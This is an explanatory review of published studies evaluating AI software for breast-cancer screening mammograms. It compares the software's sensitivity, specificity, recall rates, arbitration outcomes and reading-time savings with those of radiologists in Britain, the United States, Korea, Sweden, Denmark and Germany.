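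The software has changed as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on Norwegian screening mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with version 1.7, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0%. Under the Swedish procedure, the update would send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to two readers, with no sign that it would flag more of those they miss. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms to run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. These reruns can show how a new version ranks the images, but not how radiologists would have acted on its scores.

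## Google's mammography system in 2020 and in the NHS

In January 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that a deep-learning system built at Google made fewer errors than radiologists on mammograms from Britain and the United States. The system combined three networks, which examined single lesions, whole breasts and the full set of images. Google and its partners in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) later tested a newer version on more than 100,000 women's mammograms and ran it at screening sites in London without using its results in patients' care. The software was again accurate on its own, but human readers who reviewed its decisions rejected most of the extra cancers it had flagged.

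### Comparison with routine decisions in two countries

The British test set held mammograms from 25,856 women, a random tenth of those screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Britain invites women to screening every three years, so McKinney and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months, which is long enough to include the next screen. By this standard, 414 women had cancer. The team compared the system's output with the decisions readers had made in the clinic.

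The American test set came from a single academic hospital and covered the years 2001 to 2018. It included all 1,511 women who had a biopsy there and a random sample of those who never had one. Of the 3,097 women in the set, 686 (22%) had cancer within 27 months, compared with 1.6% in the British set. Enriching the set this way penalises the radiologists, because women usually have a biopsy after a radiologist recalls them, so the set overrepresents the radiologists' false alarms. McKinney and colleagues therefore weighted the women to restore a realistic mix. For example, if a study keeps every biopsied woman but only one in ten of the others, each of the others counts ten times.

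The table shows the AI's lead over the human readers in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where McKinney and colleagues gave them in the main text.

| AI compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| British first reader | +2.7 (−3 to 8.5) | +1.2 (0.29 to 2.1) |
| British second reader | non-inferior | non-inferior |
| British consensus after arbitration | non-inferior | non-inferior |
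| American radiologists | +9.4 (4.5 to 13.9) | +5.7 (2.6 to 8.6) |
| American radiologists, AI trained on British data only | +8.1 | +3.5 |

The system was significantly better than the British first reader in specificity but not in sensitivity. Its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher, which is about 11 of the 414 cancers, and the confidence interval ran from 3 points worse to 8.5 points better. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists the 2.7 points with the other three gains, as a reduction in missed cancers.

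The first reader is also the easiest British benchmark to beat. British women receive double reading with arbitration, and McKinney and colleagues acknowledged that their system "did not outperform this benchmark". It was non-inferior, with a margin of 5 percentage points. On 414 cancers, 5 points is about 20 women, so the result is weak evidence for dropping both human readers and better evidence for replacing one.

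The American gains were much larger, partly because the AI was compared with a single radiologist. The study also treated the radiologist's BI-RADS score as a prediction of cancer over the next 27 months, although radiologists use the score to decide what should happen now. On the other hand, the radiologists had the woman's history and earlier mammograms, and some may have had three-dimensional images, while the AI used only the latest mammogram.

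### The British-trained model and the six readers

To test how well the system would work in another country, McKinney and colleagues retrained it on the British data alone and ran it on the American test set. Its AUC was 0.757, compared with 0.811 for the version trained on data from both countries. Its sensitivity and specificity were still higher than the American radiologists', though by a smaller margin, and McKinney and colleagues suggested that hospitals might need to tune it on local data. This was an external validation on new patients and hospitals, but it barely tested the system on new equipment, because nearly all the images in both countries happened to come from machines made by one manufacturer, Hologic.

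An outside research company ran the reader study. Six American radiologists each read the same 500 mammograms from the American test set, with earlier images and the patient's history when available. The set contained 125 women with cancer, 125 with a negative biopsy and 250 who had not had a biopsy. The AI's AUC was 0.740 and the radiologists' average was 0.625, a difference of 0.115 (confidence interval 0.055 to 0.175). The AI also had a higher AUC than each of the six radiologists.

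The radiologists' average AUC of 0.625 is not far above guessing and well below the 0.814 that the 101 radiologists in the Transpara comparison averaged on other images. This is partly because of the cases. A quarter of the women had a suspicious finding that a biopsy showed to be harmless, and some of the cancers were not found until two years after the mammogram. The AI's AUC was also lower on these cases than the 0.811 it scored on the whole American set.

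The choice of readers explains another part of the AI's lead. All six were qualified to read screening mammograms in the United States, but not all had specialist training in breast imaging, and McKinney and colleagues acknowledged that more specialised readers might have set a higher standard. The BI-RADS scale also has only a few steps, so it ranks cases more coarsely than the AI's continuous score. The reader study is convincing evidence that the AI outperformed these six people on a hard set of images, but weaker evidence about radiologists in general. The comparison with thousands of routine British decisions, where the AI's lead was small, deserves more weight.

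### What the 88% saving referred to

McKinney and colleagues also simulated how the system might work within British double reading. The AI read each mammogram after the first human reader. If the two agreed, the first reader's decision stood; otherwise, the simulation used the decision that the second reader, and arbitrators where necessary, had originally made. This arrangement was as accurate as ordinary double reading and reduced the second reader's workload by 88%.

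Double reading takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women, and the simulated procedure removes 880 of them, or 44%. The simulation only replayed old decisions, so it could not measure any extra arbitrations the AI might cause, and no reader had to decide whether to believe the AI's output. A real second reader would also be left with the cases where the AI and the first reader disagreed, which probably take longer than average.

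The team also tried more extreme thresholds. With a very low one, the system cleared 41% of the healthy British women, and about one in 10,000 of the women it cleared had cancer. Among the women passed as normal by double reading, one in 182 had a cancer that the readers had missed or could not yet have seen, though this group included all the difficult cases. With a very high threshold, the system flagged 41% of the cancers, and about six in seven of the women it flagged had cancer. These results suggested that such a score could be used to sort mammograms, as the Swedish trial of Transpara later did.

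### The dispute over code and data

In October 2020, *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, a critique of the Google paper by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues. It argued that nobody outside the company could check the result. McKinney and colleagues had not released their code because, they said, it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They believed their written description was enough to rebuild the system.

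Haibe-Kains and colleagues found gaps in that description. For the network that examined lesions, the paper gave neither the learning rate, which sets how far the program adjusts its weights at each step, nor the length of training. For the network that examined the whole case, it did not name the optimisation method. It also left out the settings for data augmentation, the random alteration of training images to give the program more variety to learn from. Such choices can change a network's performance considerably. Haibe-Kains and colleagues wrote that if privacy prevented Google from releasing the images, it could at least have published the system's prediction and the true outcome for each case, so that others could redo the statistics. Because the paper lacked such material, they called it "a promotion of a closed technology".

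McKinney and six colleagues replied in the same issue and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They pointed out that the British images came from OPTIMAM, a database that any researcher could apply to use and from which another group had already published results. They said Google did not have the right to share the American hospital's images. Most of the code built on components that Google had already made public, and they considered the rest, which moved data around and coordinated Google's computers, of little scientific value. They refused to release the trained model because, they said, regulators would class it as a medical device, people might misuse it, and attackers might be able to extract information about the patients in the training data. They also said that medical technology had to remain a sustainable business.

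The addendum supplied the missing settings, and the open database met part of the complaint about data. The reply did not take up the proposal to publish predictions and outcomes, which would have avoided most of the problems with releasing the model. Someone with the OPTIMAM images could build a similar system from the published description, but its accuracy would be weak evidence of the accuracy of Google's system, because the weights would differ. Testing Google's system itself therefore required Google's cooperation. In 2026, Google employees and researchers from the NHS and several universities published large new tests.

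### The test on 115,973 women

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated version 1.2 of the system on old mammograms from five NHS screening services. They selected 25,000 women from each, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016, and analysed 115,973. They again counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, 2,001 in total. The programme had found 876 of these at the original screen, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next screen three years later.

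The AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. Both figures look low because the programme had not found more than half of the counted cancers at that screen, and some of these did not exist yet. The AI flagged about 1,080 cancers and the first reader about 870. Of the cancers the AI flagged, the programme had also found around 800 at the time. The other 280 or so were in women who had received the all-clear, and they include 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the cancers found at the next screen.

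Not all of these 280 early warnings would have been useful. The system marks suspicious areas as well as flagging the woman. It marked the correct breast for 88% of the interval cancers it flagged, but the right spot for only 58% of those whose exact position the researchers could check. If a woman returns for tests because of a harmless shadow, the clinic might miss the tumour elsewhere.

The drawback was more false alarms. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader, so it flagged about 1,000 more healthy women. This met the non-inferiority margin of 5 points, but the margin was generous, since a system with nearly twice as many false alarms as the first reader would also have met it. Kelly and colleagues themselves warn that small losses of specificity can mean many more unnecessary tests.

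Unlike the 2020 version, this one was also significantly more sensitive than the consensus decision. Part of that lead came from recalling more women, since the AI alone would have recalled 6.5% and the programme recalled 4.0%. Kelly and colleagues had set the threshold to favour sensitivity. They later found that a stricter threshold, matched to human specificity, could reduce false alarms and keep detection competitive.

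The AI did best on women attending for the first time, who made up only about one in seven of those screened and had no earlier mammograms for a reader to compare. It recalled 7.1% of these women, against 11.8% for the first reader, and flagged slightly more of the cancers. Subtracting first screens from the totals gives recall rates at later screens of about 6.4% for the AI and about 4.5% for the first reader. This fits the earlier evidence that previous mammograms, which the system does not use, help radiologists avoid false alarms.

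Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. But some groups were small (only 21 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer), and they excluded younger women without a follow-up screen, a group that may include many women who find it hard to attend.

### Silent running at 12 London sites

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues connected the system to two of the services, which ran 12 screening sites across London. It analysed 9,266 women's mammograms as they arrived, but its output did not affect their care. The AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the screen, whereas the first human reading took about two days.

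Kelly and colleagues had chosen the AI's threshold for each service from historical mammograms, but after about two weeks the AI was flagging far more women than the first readers recalled. The team then raised the threshold, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's and fewer than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
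|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

Service 1 came down to the target. Service 2 was still more than 5 points above its first readers.

The system ranked the new mammograms about as well as the old ones, with an AUC of 0.98 on both, calculated per breast and counting only cancers found at screening. But distribution shift made its scores generally higher on the new images, so a threshold that had suited 2016 flagged too many women in 2023.

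New equipment was probably a large part of the cause. In the retrospective test, the AI had flagged 6.3% of women whose images came from Hologic's older Lorad Selenia machine and 10.9% of those whose images came from its newer Selenia Dimensions. The newer machine supplied only about 1 in 18 of the images from those two models, so it barely affected the overall recall rate. If the London sites had mostly changed over by 2023, a recall rate of around 11% is about what the old threshold would produce. Kelly and colleagues also report that human readers had become less inclined to recall women over the eight years, especially at service 2, which widened the gap with the AI, and that the mix of women varied from week to week.

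Resetting the threshold is easy because it doesn't change the network's weights, but it is hard to check that the new setting is right. In the first two weeks service 1 supplied 1,358 usable cases. At that service's cancer rate, about 10 of these women would have had a cancer that screening could find, which is far too few to measure sensitivity, and interval cancers would take years to appear. The team therefore relied on the recall rate. A recall rate can rise because the scanner has changed or because more women have cancer, and cancer was more common in the second period. Kelly and colleagues expect that adjusting the threshold will handle moderate shifts, but that a major change in how machines produce images may require retraining.

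Differences between manufacturers may also matter. Only 0.9% of the images used to train version 1.2 came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the English programme. Kelly and colleagues found broadly consistent accuracy across manufacturers. In the companion study of arbitration, readers working with the AI did somewhat worse than two human readers on Siemens images, but that comparison included only 35 cancers.

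### How arbitration removed the extra cancers

When AI replaces the second reader, it often disagrees with the first reader, which sends more women to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues could only count the cancers that would reach arbitration or further tests. By that measure, a first reader with AI found 17.7% more cancers than two human readers at the services that arbitrate every recall, and 20.2% more at those that arbitrate only disagreements.

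Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had real readers arbitrate. They used the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres in two study arms. One arm used the original decisions of both human readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with the AI's. Under each centre's own rules, 8,732 cases went to arbitration. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, judged them on normal workstations. They saw any earlier mammograms, the previous readers' notes and, in the AI arm, boxes around the areas the system flagged as suspicious, but no score. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, and the group prepared with a short video and 100 practice cases.

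The table converts Warren and colleagues' published percentages into numbers of women. "Flagged" means at least one of the two readers, human or AI, recommended recalling the woman, and "recalled" means she was still marked for recall after arbitration.

| | Women | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 352 | 349 | 325 | 352 | 326 |
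| Interval cancers | 136 | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 235 | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) |
| All cancers | 723 | 473 | 356 | 403 | 347 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 5,300 | about 1,400 | about 3,900 | about 1,600 |

The AI arm identified 70 more cancers than the arm without AI before arbitration, but only 9 more after it. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and chance could easily produce that difference (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2 points). The AI arm was non-inferior on sensitivity and specificity, so the procedure looked safe by that standard, but Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with AI had not led to earlier detection.

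The readers overruled the AI when it flagged 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom had interval cancers or cancers found at the next screen. The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of these women. In 36 of them (43%), the AI had marked the wrong place, so a panel that looked there and saw nothing had good reason to overrule it. In 20 it had marked the tumour along with other, harmless spots, and in 24 it had marked only the tumour. The remaining 4 women had more than one tumour, and the AI had found one and missed another.

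Earlier mammograms also seem to have counted against the AI. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women in the AI arm's arbitrations. A reader may see that a marked area has not changed in three years, and knows that the AI has not made that comparison. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable in cases with earlier images, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits. Most said they "somewhat trusted" it.

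The readers were usually right to overrule the AI. They rejected its flags on 2,307 healthy women, and about 1 in 26 of all the women whose flags they dismissed had cancer or developed it within 39 months. That was more than twice the rate among all the women in the study, so the flags had some predictive value. But it was far below the 20% of final recalls that were cancer, and routinely accepting such flags would have sent thousands more healthy women for tests.

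In the Swedish trial, radiologists saw a risk score before reading, and they found more cancers. In London the arbitrators saw boxes without scores, so a faint suspicion looked the same as a near-certainty. The scores may have helped, but the two studies also differ in software, country and much else. Warren and colleagues propose showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each box, building earlier mammograms into the system, and telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer. Another option is to send women with the highest scores straight for tests, without arbitration.

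Publicity for the two papers focused on the AI's stand-alone results. In Imperial College London's announcement, O'Hare wrote that the AI had detected more cancers and had fewer false positives than humans. On its own, the AI raised more false alarms than the first reader overall, and fewer only at women's first screens. In the arbitration study, the AI arm ended with slightly fewer false alarms, but only after human readers had rejected most of the system's mistakes. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* did report that a third expert had to step in more often when one of the readers was an AI.

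### How much reading time the system saved

Those extra arbitrations reduce the saving in labour. Kelly and colleagues calculated the saving for all five services, counting each arbitration as five single readings. That ratio came from older British data, in which arbitrations averaged 132 seconds and single readings 25.

| | Two human readers | First reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening readings | 249,916 | 133,943 |
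| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Arbitrations, as equivalent readings | 38,700 | 62,040 |
| Total equivalent readings | 288,616 | 195,983 |

Screening readings fell by 46% rather than half because the AI could not process the images of about 9,000 women, for example because of breast implants or extra views, and these women still needed two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 60%. Together these changes cut reading time by 32%. The 88% reduction estimated in 2020 counted only second readings and included no extra arbitrations. As a share of all screening readings, it equals 44%, close to the later 46%.

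The result is not very sensitive to the five-to-one ratio. If an arbitration took as long as ten readings, the saving would be 21%, and it would disappear only at about 25 readings. Warren and colleagues report a saving of 40% for their two centres, but their own counts give about 34% if an arbitration takes as long as five readings. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall.

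Some services let specially trained radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the AI could reduce the radiographers' work while adding to that of radiologists, who are in short supply. Neither study measured the cost of the clinics where recalled women have their tests.

The system also faced practical obstacles. NHS rules required two human readers. The national screening software could not accept an AI's result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not give. Eight of the nine services whose staff the researchers interviewed still tracked each woman's progress on paper. Google had licensed the system in 2022 to iCAD, an American breast-imaging company. The two companies were still seeking regulatory approval for its use as a second reader, according to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, an article from the education company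 DeepLearning.AI. Warren and colleagues hoped their findings would help prospective trials of AI in breast screening, such as Britain's EDITH trial.

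## Mammography algorithms tested by outsiders in 2020

Critics of Google's 2020 paper objected that nobody outside the company could run its system. Two other projects published that year avoided this problem. In one, a non-profit organisation ran competitors' programs on images the competitors never saw. In the other, a Swedish research team compared three commercial products on mammograms from the same women. The results were less favourable to AI than those Lunit, a company in Seoul, published after testing its own product.

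### Lunit's reader study

In *Changes in cancer detection and false-positive recall in mammography using artificial intelligence*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe how Lunit built Insight MMG, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and scores each breast. The team collected 170,230 examinations from five institutions in South Korea, the United States and Britain, including 36,468 from women with cancer. Radiologists had outlined the tumour in 87% of the cancers. The network learned first from small patches of the outlined images, then from whole mammograms. Lunit funded the study and employed three of its eight authors.

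The program's AUC was 0.959 on images held back from training, but those images came from the same five institutions as the training images, so this was not an external validation. A version that Kim and colleagues trained only on Korean images had an AUC of 0.974 on Korean mammograms, 0.909 on American ones and 0.871 on British ones. Adding American and British images to the training raised the last two figures to 0.953 and 0.938, but a hospital in a fourth country would not have local images in the training data.

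The algorithm ranked cases more consistently across countries than it classified them at a fixed threshold. The team set one threshold for all three countries, aiming for 90% sensitivity. Sensitivity was above 90% in all three, but specificity was 91.7% on the Korean images, 80.2% on the American ones and 76.8% on the British ones, even though each set had the same mix of cancerous, benign and normal cases.

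In the reader study, 14 Korean radiologists read 320 screening mammograms, half from women with cancer. Seven were breast specialists and seven were general radiologists. Each radiologist scored each mammogram without help, then saw the AI's output and could change the score. The images came from two Korean hospitals, one of which had also supplied training data.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
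|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.940 | 88.8% | 81.9% |
| Radiologists without AI | 0.810 | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 0.881 | 84.8% | 74.6% |

The AI did better than each of the 14 radiologists. General radiologists gained the most from its help. Their AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.869, while the specialists' rose from 0.847 to 0.892. The radiologists were more willing to accept a new suspicion from the program than to drop one of their own, and with its help they closed about 70% of the gap with the AI in sensitivity but only about a quarter of the gap in specificity.

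The radiologists were reading under conditions very different from their normal work. They would have recalled 28% of the women without cancer, a rate no screening programme would accept. Two fifths of the women without cancer had a benign finding, and some of the cancers had been missed in the original mammogram reading and found by ultrasound. The AI cleared only 43% of the benign calcium deposits, against 52% for the unaided radiologists, but with just 28 such cases the difference could be chance. Kim and colleagues called for prospective studies at the normal rate of cancer.

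### The DREAM challenge

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge was a public competition that ran from 2016 to 2017 on a platform owned by Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*. Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health-care provider, supplied 144,231 examinations, and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm supplied 166,578. In both sets, about 1.1% of the women were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of a mammogram.

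Competitors could not download or view the images. Each team packed its program into a container, a file that bundles software with everything it needs to run, and the organisers ran it behind a firewall on computers donated by IBM and Amazon. Teams could train their programs on half of the American data. The organisers scored each team's trial versions on another 20%, allowing nine attempts at most so that teams could not tune their programs to the answers. They kept the remaining 30% for the final test and used the Swedish data only for testing.

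Of 126 teams, 31 submitted a program for the final test. The median AUC was 0.611, little better than guessing. The best program, from the French company Therapixel, reached 0.855. At a threshold that matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, its specificity was 68.5%, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. Out of every 1,000 women without cancer, the program would have recalled 315 and the radiologists 95.

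This is partly because the training data included only 669 women with cancer, and the labels recorded whether a breast had cancer but not where. Teams that also had their own images with outlined tumours did significantly better. Lunit's paper used more than 31,000 outlined cancers. The short 12-month follow-up also favoured the radiologists.

In a second contest, the programs also received each woman's earlier mammograms, age and risk factors, but the best AUC was practically unchanged at 0.858. Because radiologists benefit from earlier images, Schaffter and colleagues suspected that the teams had not made full use of them.

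The organisers then invited the eight best teams to work together on an ensemble. It combined the programs' scores by logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of cancer. A second version also took the radiologist's decision as an input, 1 for recall and 0 for no recall. That decision usually had a large effect on the result, but strong agreement among the programs could outweigh it.

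### The ensemble in Los Angeles

The organisers published the ensemble's code, so others could run it without asking permission. Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, tested it on 37,317 examinations at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They included extra cancers and false alarms, then weighted the cases to restore the natural proportions. About 59% of the examinations were of White women, whereas the two earlier groups had been heavily White. Several of the challenge's organisers and competitors were co-authors, so this test on new patients was not run entirely by outsiders.

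The table gives the specificity of each method at a threshold that matched the radiologists' sensitivity in that place.

| | Washington State | Stockholm, first reader | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 85.9% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Specificity: radiologists | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Specificity: best single program | 66.3% | 88% | 65.1% |
| Specificity: ensemble | 76.1% | 92.5% | 69.7% |
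| Specificity: ensemble plus radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% |

In every data set, the ensemble did better than the single programs but worse than the radiologists. Adding the radiologist's decision to the ensemble gave a small gain in the two original data sets. Schaffter and colleagues estimated that this combination could cut the US recall rate from 9.5% to 8%, sparing more than half a million women a year unnecessary tests. They acknowledged that this was theoretical, because no radiologist had seen the programs' output.

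Two further comparisons showed no gain. In Stockholm, two radiologists reading together had a specificity of 98.5%, and combining their joint decision with the ensemble gave 98.1%. Schaffter and colleagues thought the model gave the joint decision too little weight because it was trained on single radiologists' decisions. At UCLA, the combined model was no better than the single radiologist who had originally read the mammogram.

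The ensemble's AUC was 0.85 at UCLA, compared with 0.90 in Washington and 0.92 in Stockholm. Equipment is an unlikely cause of the difference, since Hsu and colleagues describe the machines as similar in all three places. The ensemble did particularly badly among women who had already had breast cancer, with a sensitivity of 59.6% against 85.0% for the radiologists. It also did worse among Hispanic women. Hsu and colleagues suspect underspecification, meaning that several models can fit the training data equally well after learning different things, and differences in their performance appear only when they are tested on new patients.

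Performance can fall much further when models are trained on smaller datasets. Xiaoqin Wang of the University of Kentucky and colleagues tested six models trained on the same public collection of mammograms. According to HealthExec's *Inconsistent AI*, their AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 on that collection and from 0.44 to 0.65 on three others.

### Three commercial products on the same women

A hospital choosing between products cannot compare them using papers from separate manufacturers, because each paper uses different images. In *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment of Screening Mammograms*, Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) ran three products on the mammograms of 8,805 women screened in Stockholm, 739 of whom had a cancer diagnosis at screening or within the next 12 months. The researchers called the products AI-1, AI-2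 and AI-3 and did not name the makers. The Stockholm County Council paid for the study, according to MDedge, a medical news service.

The researchers set each product's threshold so that its specificity equalled the first readers' 96.6%, then compared sensitivities.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Cancers flagged, of 739 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | 0.956 | 81.9% | 605 |
| AI-2 | 0.922 | 67.0% | 495 |
| AI-3 | 0.920 | 67.4% | 498 |
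| First reader | – | 77.4% | 572 |
| Second reader | – | 80.1% | 592 |

AI-1 detected more cancers than the first reader and about as many as the second, while the other two algorithms each missed a third of the cancers. If only one product had been tested, the conclusion about whether AI equals radiologists would have been correct for that product but would have depended on which one was chosen.

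The AUCs understate the difference between the algorithms. AI-1's was only about 0.035 higher than the others', but at the threshold that Swedish screening requires, AI-1 found some 110 more cancers. AI-2's AUC of 0.92 was also higher than radiologists achieved in any of the reader studies described so far, so its manufacturer could have presented it as superhuman based on a laboratory comparison.

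The amount of training data may account for some of the difference. MDedge reports that AI-2 had learned from 10,000 images with cancer and AI-3 from 6,000. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) later identified the best performer as Lunit's Insight MMG. Lunit's paper, by Kim and colleagues, included 36,468 cancers, or roughly 73,000 images at two views of each affected breast. It found that accuracy rose steadily as cancers were added to the training set, from an AUC of 0.919 with 3,000 cancers to 0.974 with 30,156. The products differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show how much the data contributed.

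An AI's relative performance also depends on the radiologists it is compared with. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, an AI and the radiologists had similar sensitivity (67.1% and 69.9%), but the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the radiologists 22.5%. The AI looks excellent beside those radiologists, but its recall rate would be more than double the usual one in Stockholm.

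The comparison also depends on whether the benchmark is one reader or two. In Denmark, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, found that an AI alone matched the first reader's sensitivity of about 63% but fell well short of the 74% that double reading achieved. When Salim and colleagues counted a woman as flagged if either AI-1 or the first reader flagged her, sensitivity rose to 88.6%, but specificity fell to 93.0%, which doubled the false alarms. In practice, a consensus discussion would have to remove the false alarms, and a study of archived images could not measure how well it would do so.

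### ScreenTrustCAD

Three members of the Swedish team then tested the winning product in a working clinic. Between April 2021 and June 2022, the ScreenTrustCAD study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. Two radiologists and Insight MMG independently read every mammogram. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case, with access to the AI's score and markings, and decided whether to recall the woman.

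Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which women each combination of readers would have sent to discussion, and what happened to them afterwards. This paired design needs far fewer participants than a randomised trial because each woman serves as her own comparison, so differences between the women cannot distort the result. Dembrower and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin at a 15% relative loss of detected cancers because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier Swedish study had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter.

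| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Had a biopsy | 386 | 403 | 349 | 414 |
| Cancers detected | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Invasive cancers | 195 | 200 | 187 | 206 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 15.3% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 15.7% |

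Replacing the second radiologist with AI raised cancer detection by 4% (confidence interval 0% to 9%), which was non-inferior and narrowly superior. This arrangement added 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged but would have missed 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged, for a net gain of 11. AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists.

The AI and one radiologist sent 21% more women to discussion than two radiologists did, yet the number of recalls fell by 4%. The discussion removed the extra false alarms, as it did in the London study of Google's system, but here the panel still recalled some of the women with the extra cancers. The AI had marked the right spot in all 19 cancers that only it had flagged. This is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because if the panel had looked at a wrong mark and seen nothing, it would have sent the woman home and her cancer would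 not have been counted.

Per 100,000 women, the arrangement would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. If a discussion takes as long as five readings, total reading time would fall by about 39%.

A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), tested a different product, Transpara, in much the same way in 15,356 women. Adding Transpara as a third reader raised the number of cancers detected from 105 to 115, compared with a rise from 250 to 269 in Stockholm, and increased recalls from 689 to 838. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI had flagged were of the slower-growing luminal A type, while four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would have detected about 110 cancers, a gain over 105 that could be due to chance. In Stockholm, Dembrower and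 colleagues found no significant difference in the kinds of cancer that each combination of readers detected.

### Limits of the Stockholm study

The figures for each strategy are reconstructions, because the panel always had three readings. When only the AI had flagged a woman, the panel knew that two radiologists had not. It recalled 87 of these 1,898 women, fewer than 5%, compared with 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. About 22% of the 87 had cancer, a higher share than among the other recalled women. A follow-up paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, also reports that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. Dembrower and colleagues conclude that the panel probably dismissed some cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, so the study may underestimate the software.

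The result for AI alone is the most hypothetical. It would have cut recalls by 47%, but the panel that chose whom to recall could see when a radiologist had flagged the same mammogram as the AI. Without that information, the panel might have recalled more healthy women or missed some of the cancers. Dembrower and colleagues also note that under this strategy no doctor would look at most mammograms, which raises questions of responsibility and public acceptance.

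The design also rules out a comparison of interval cancers between strategies. Women whose cancers were flagged only by the AI were treated, so their outcomes under ordinary double reading are unknown. The randomised Swedish trial of Transpara allows that comparison because its two groups received different screening. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow their own participants for 23 months to estimate sensitivity and check whether any interval cancers had been flagged and then dismissed.

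The study took place at one hospital, on one model of Philips machine, with 11 radiologists who had a median of 17 years' experience. It excluded women with breast implants, for whom Lunit had not validated the software. The team had set the AI's threshold using 6,625 older examinations, aiming for a 2% gain in detection, and the gain in the live study exceeded that target. Dembrower and colleagues concluded that clinics may have to recalibrate such software repeatedly, and noted that no standard procedure existed for detecting when its performance drifts.

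The study was mostly independent of the manufacturer. Swedish public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society provided grants, and the funders had no part in the design or analysis. But Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and the senior author, Fredrik Strand, had received speaker fees from the company.

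## Mammography AI in routine screening in Germany and Scotland

The two Swedish studies each took place at a single hospital or reading unit, while the German study covered 12 screening sites whose radiologists could choose whether to use an AI product. In Scotland, a team connected another product to a working NHS screening centre. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in both countries, but the German result depends heavily on statistical adjustment, and the Scottish one leaves out more than a third of the women who attended.

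### How German radiologists used the software

The German study, PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023 inside the national screening programme for women aged 50 to 69. In that programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women, whose mammograms were taken on machines from five manufacturers and read by 119 radiologists. The AI software was Vara MG, made by the Berlin company Vara, whose employees were among the paper's authors.

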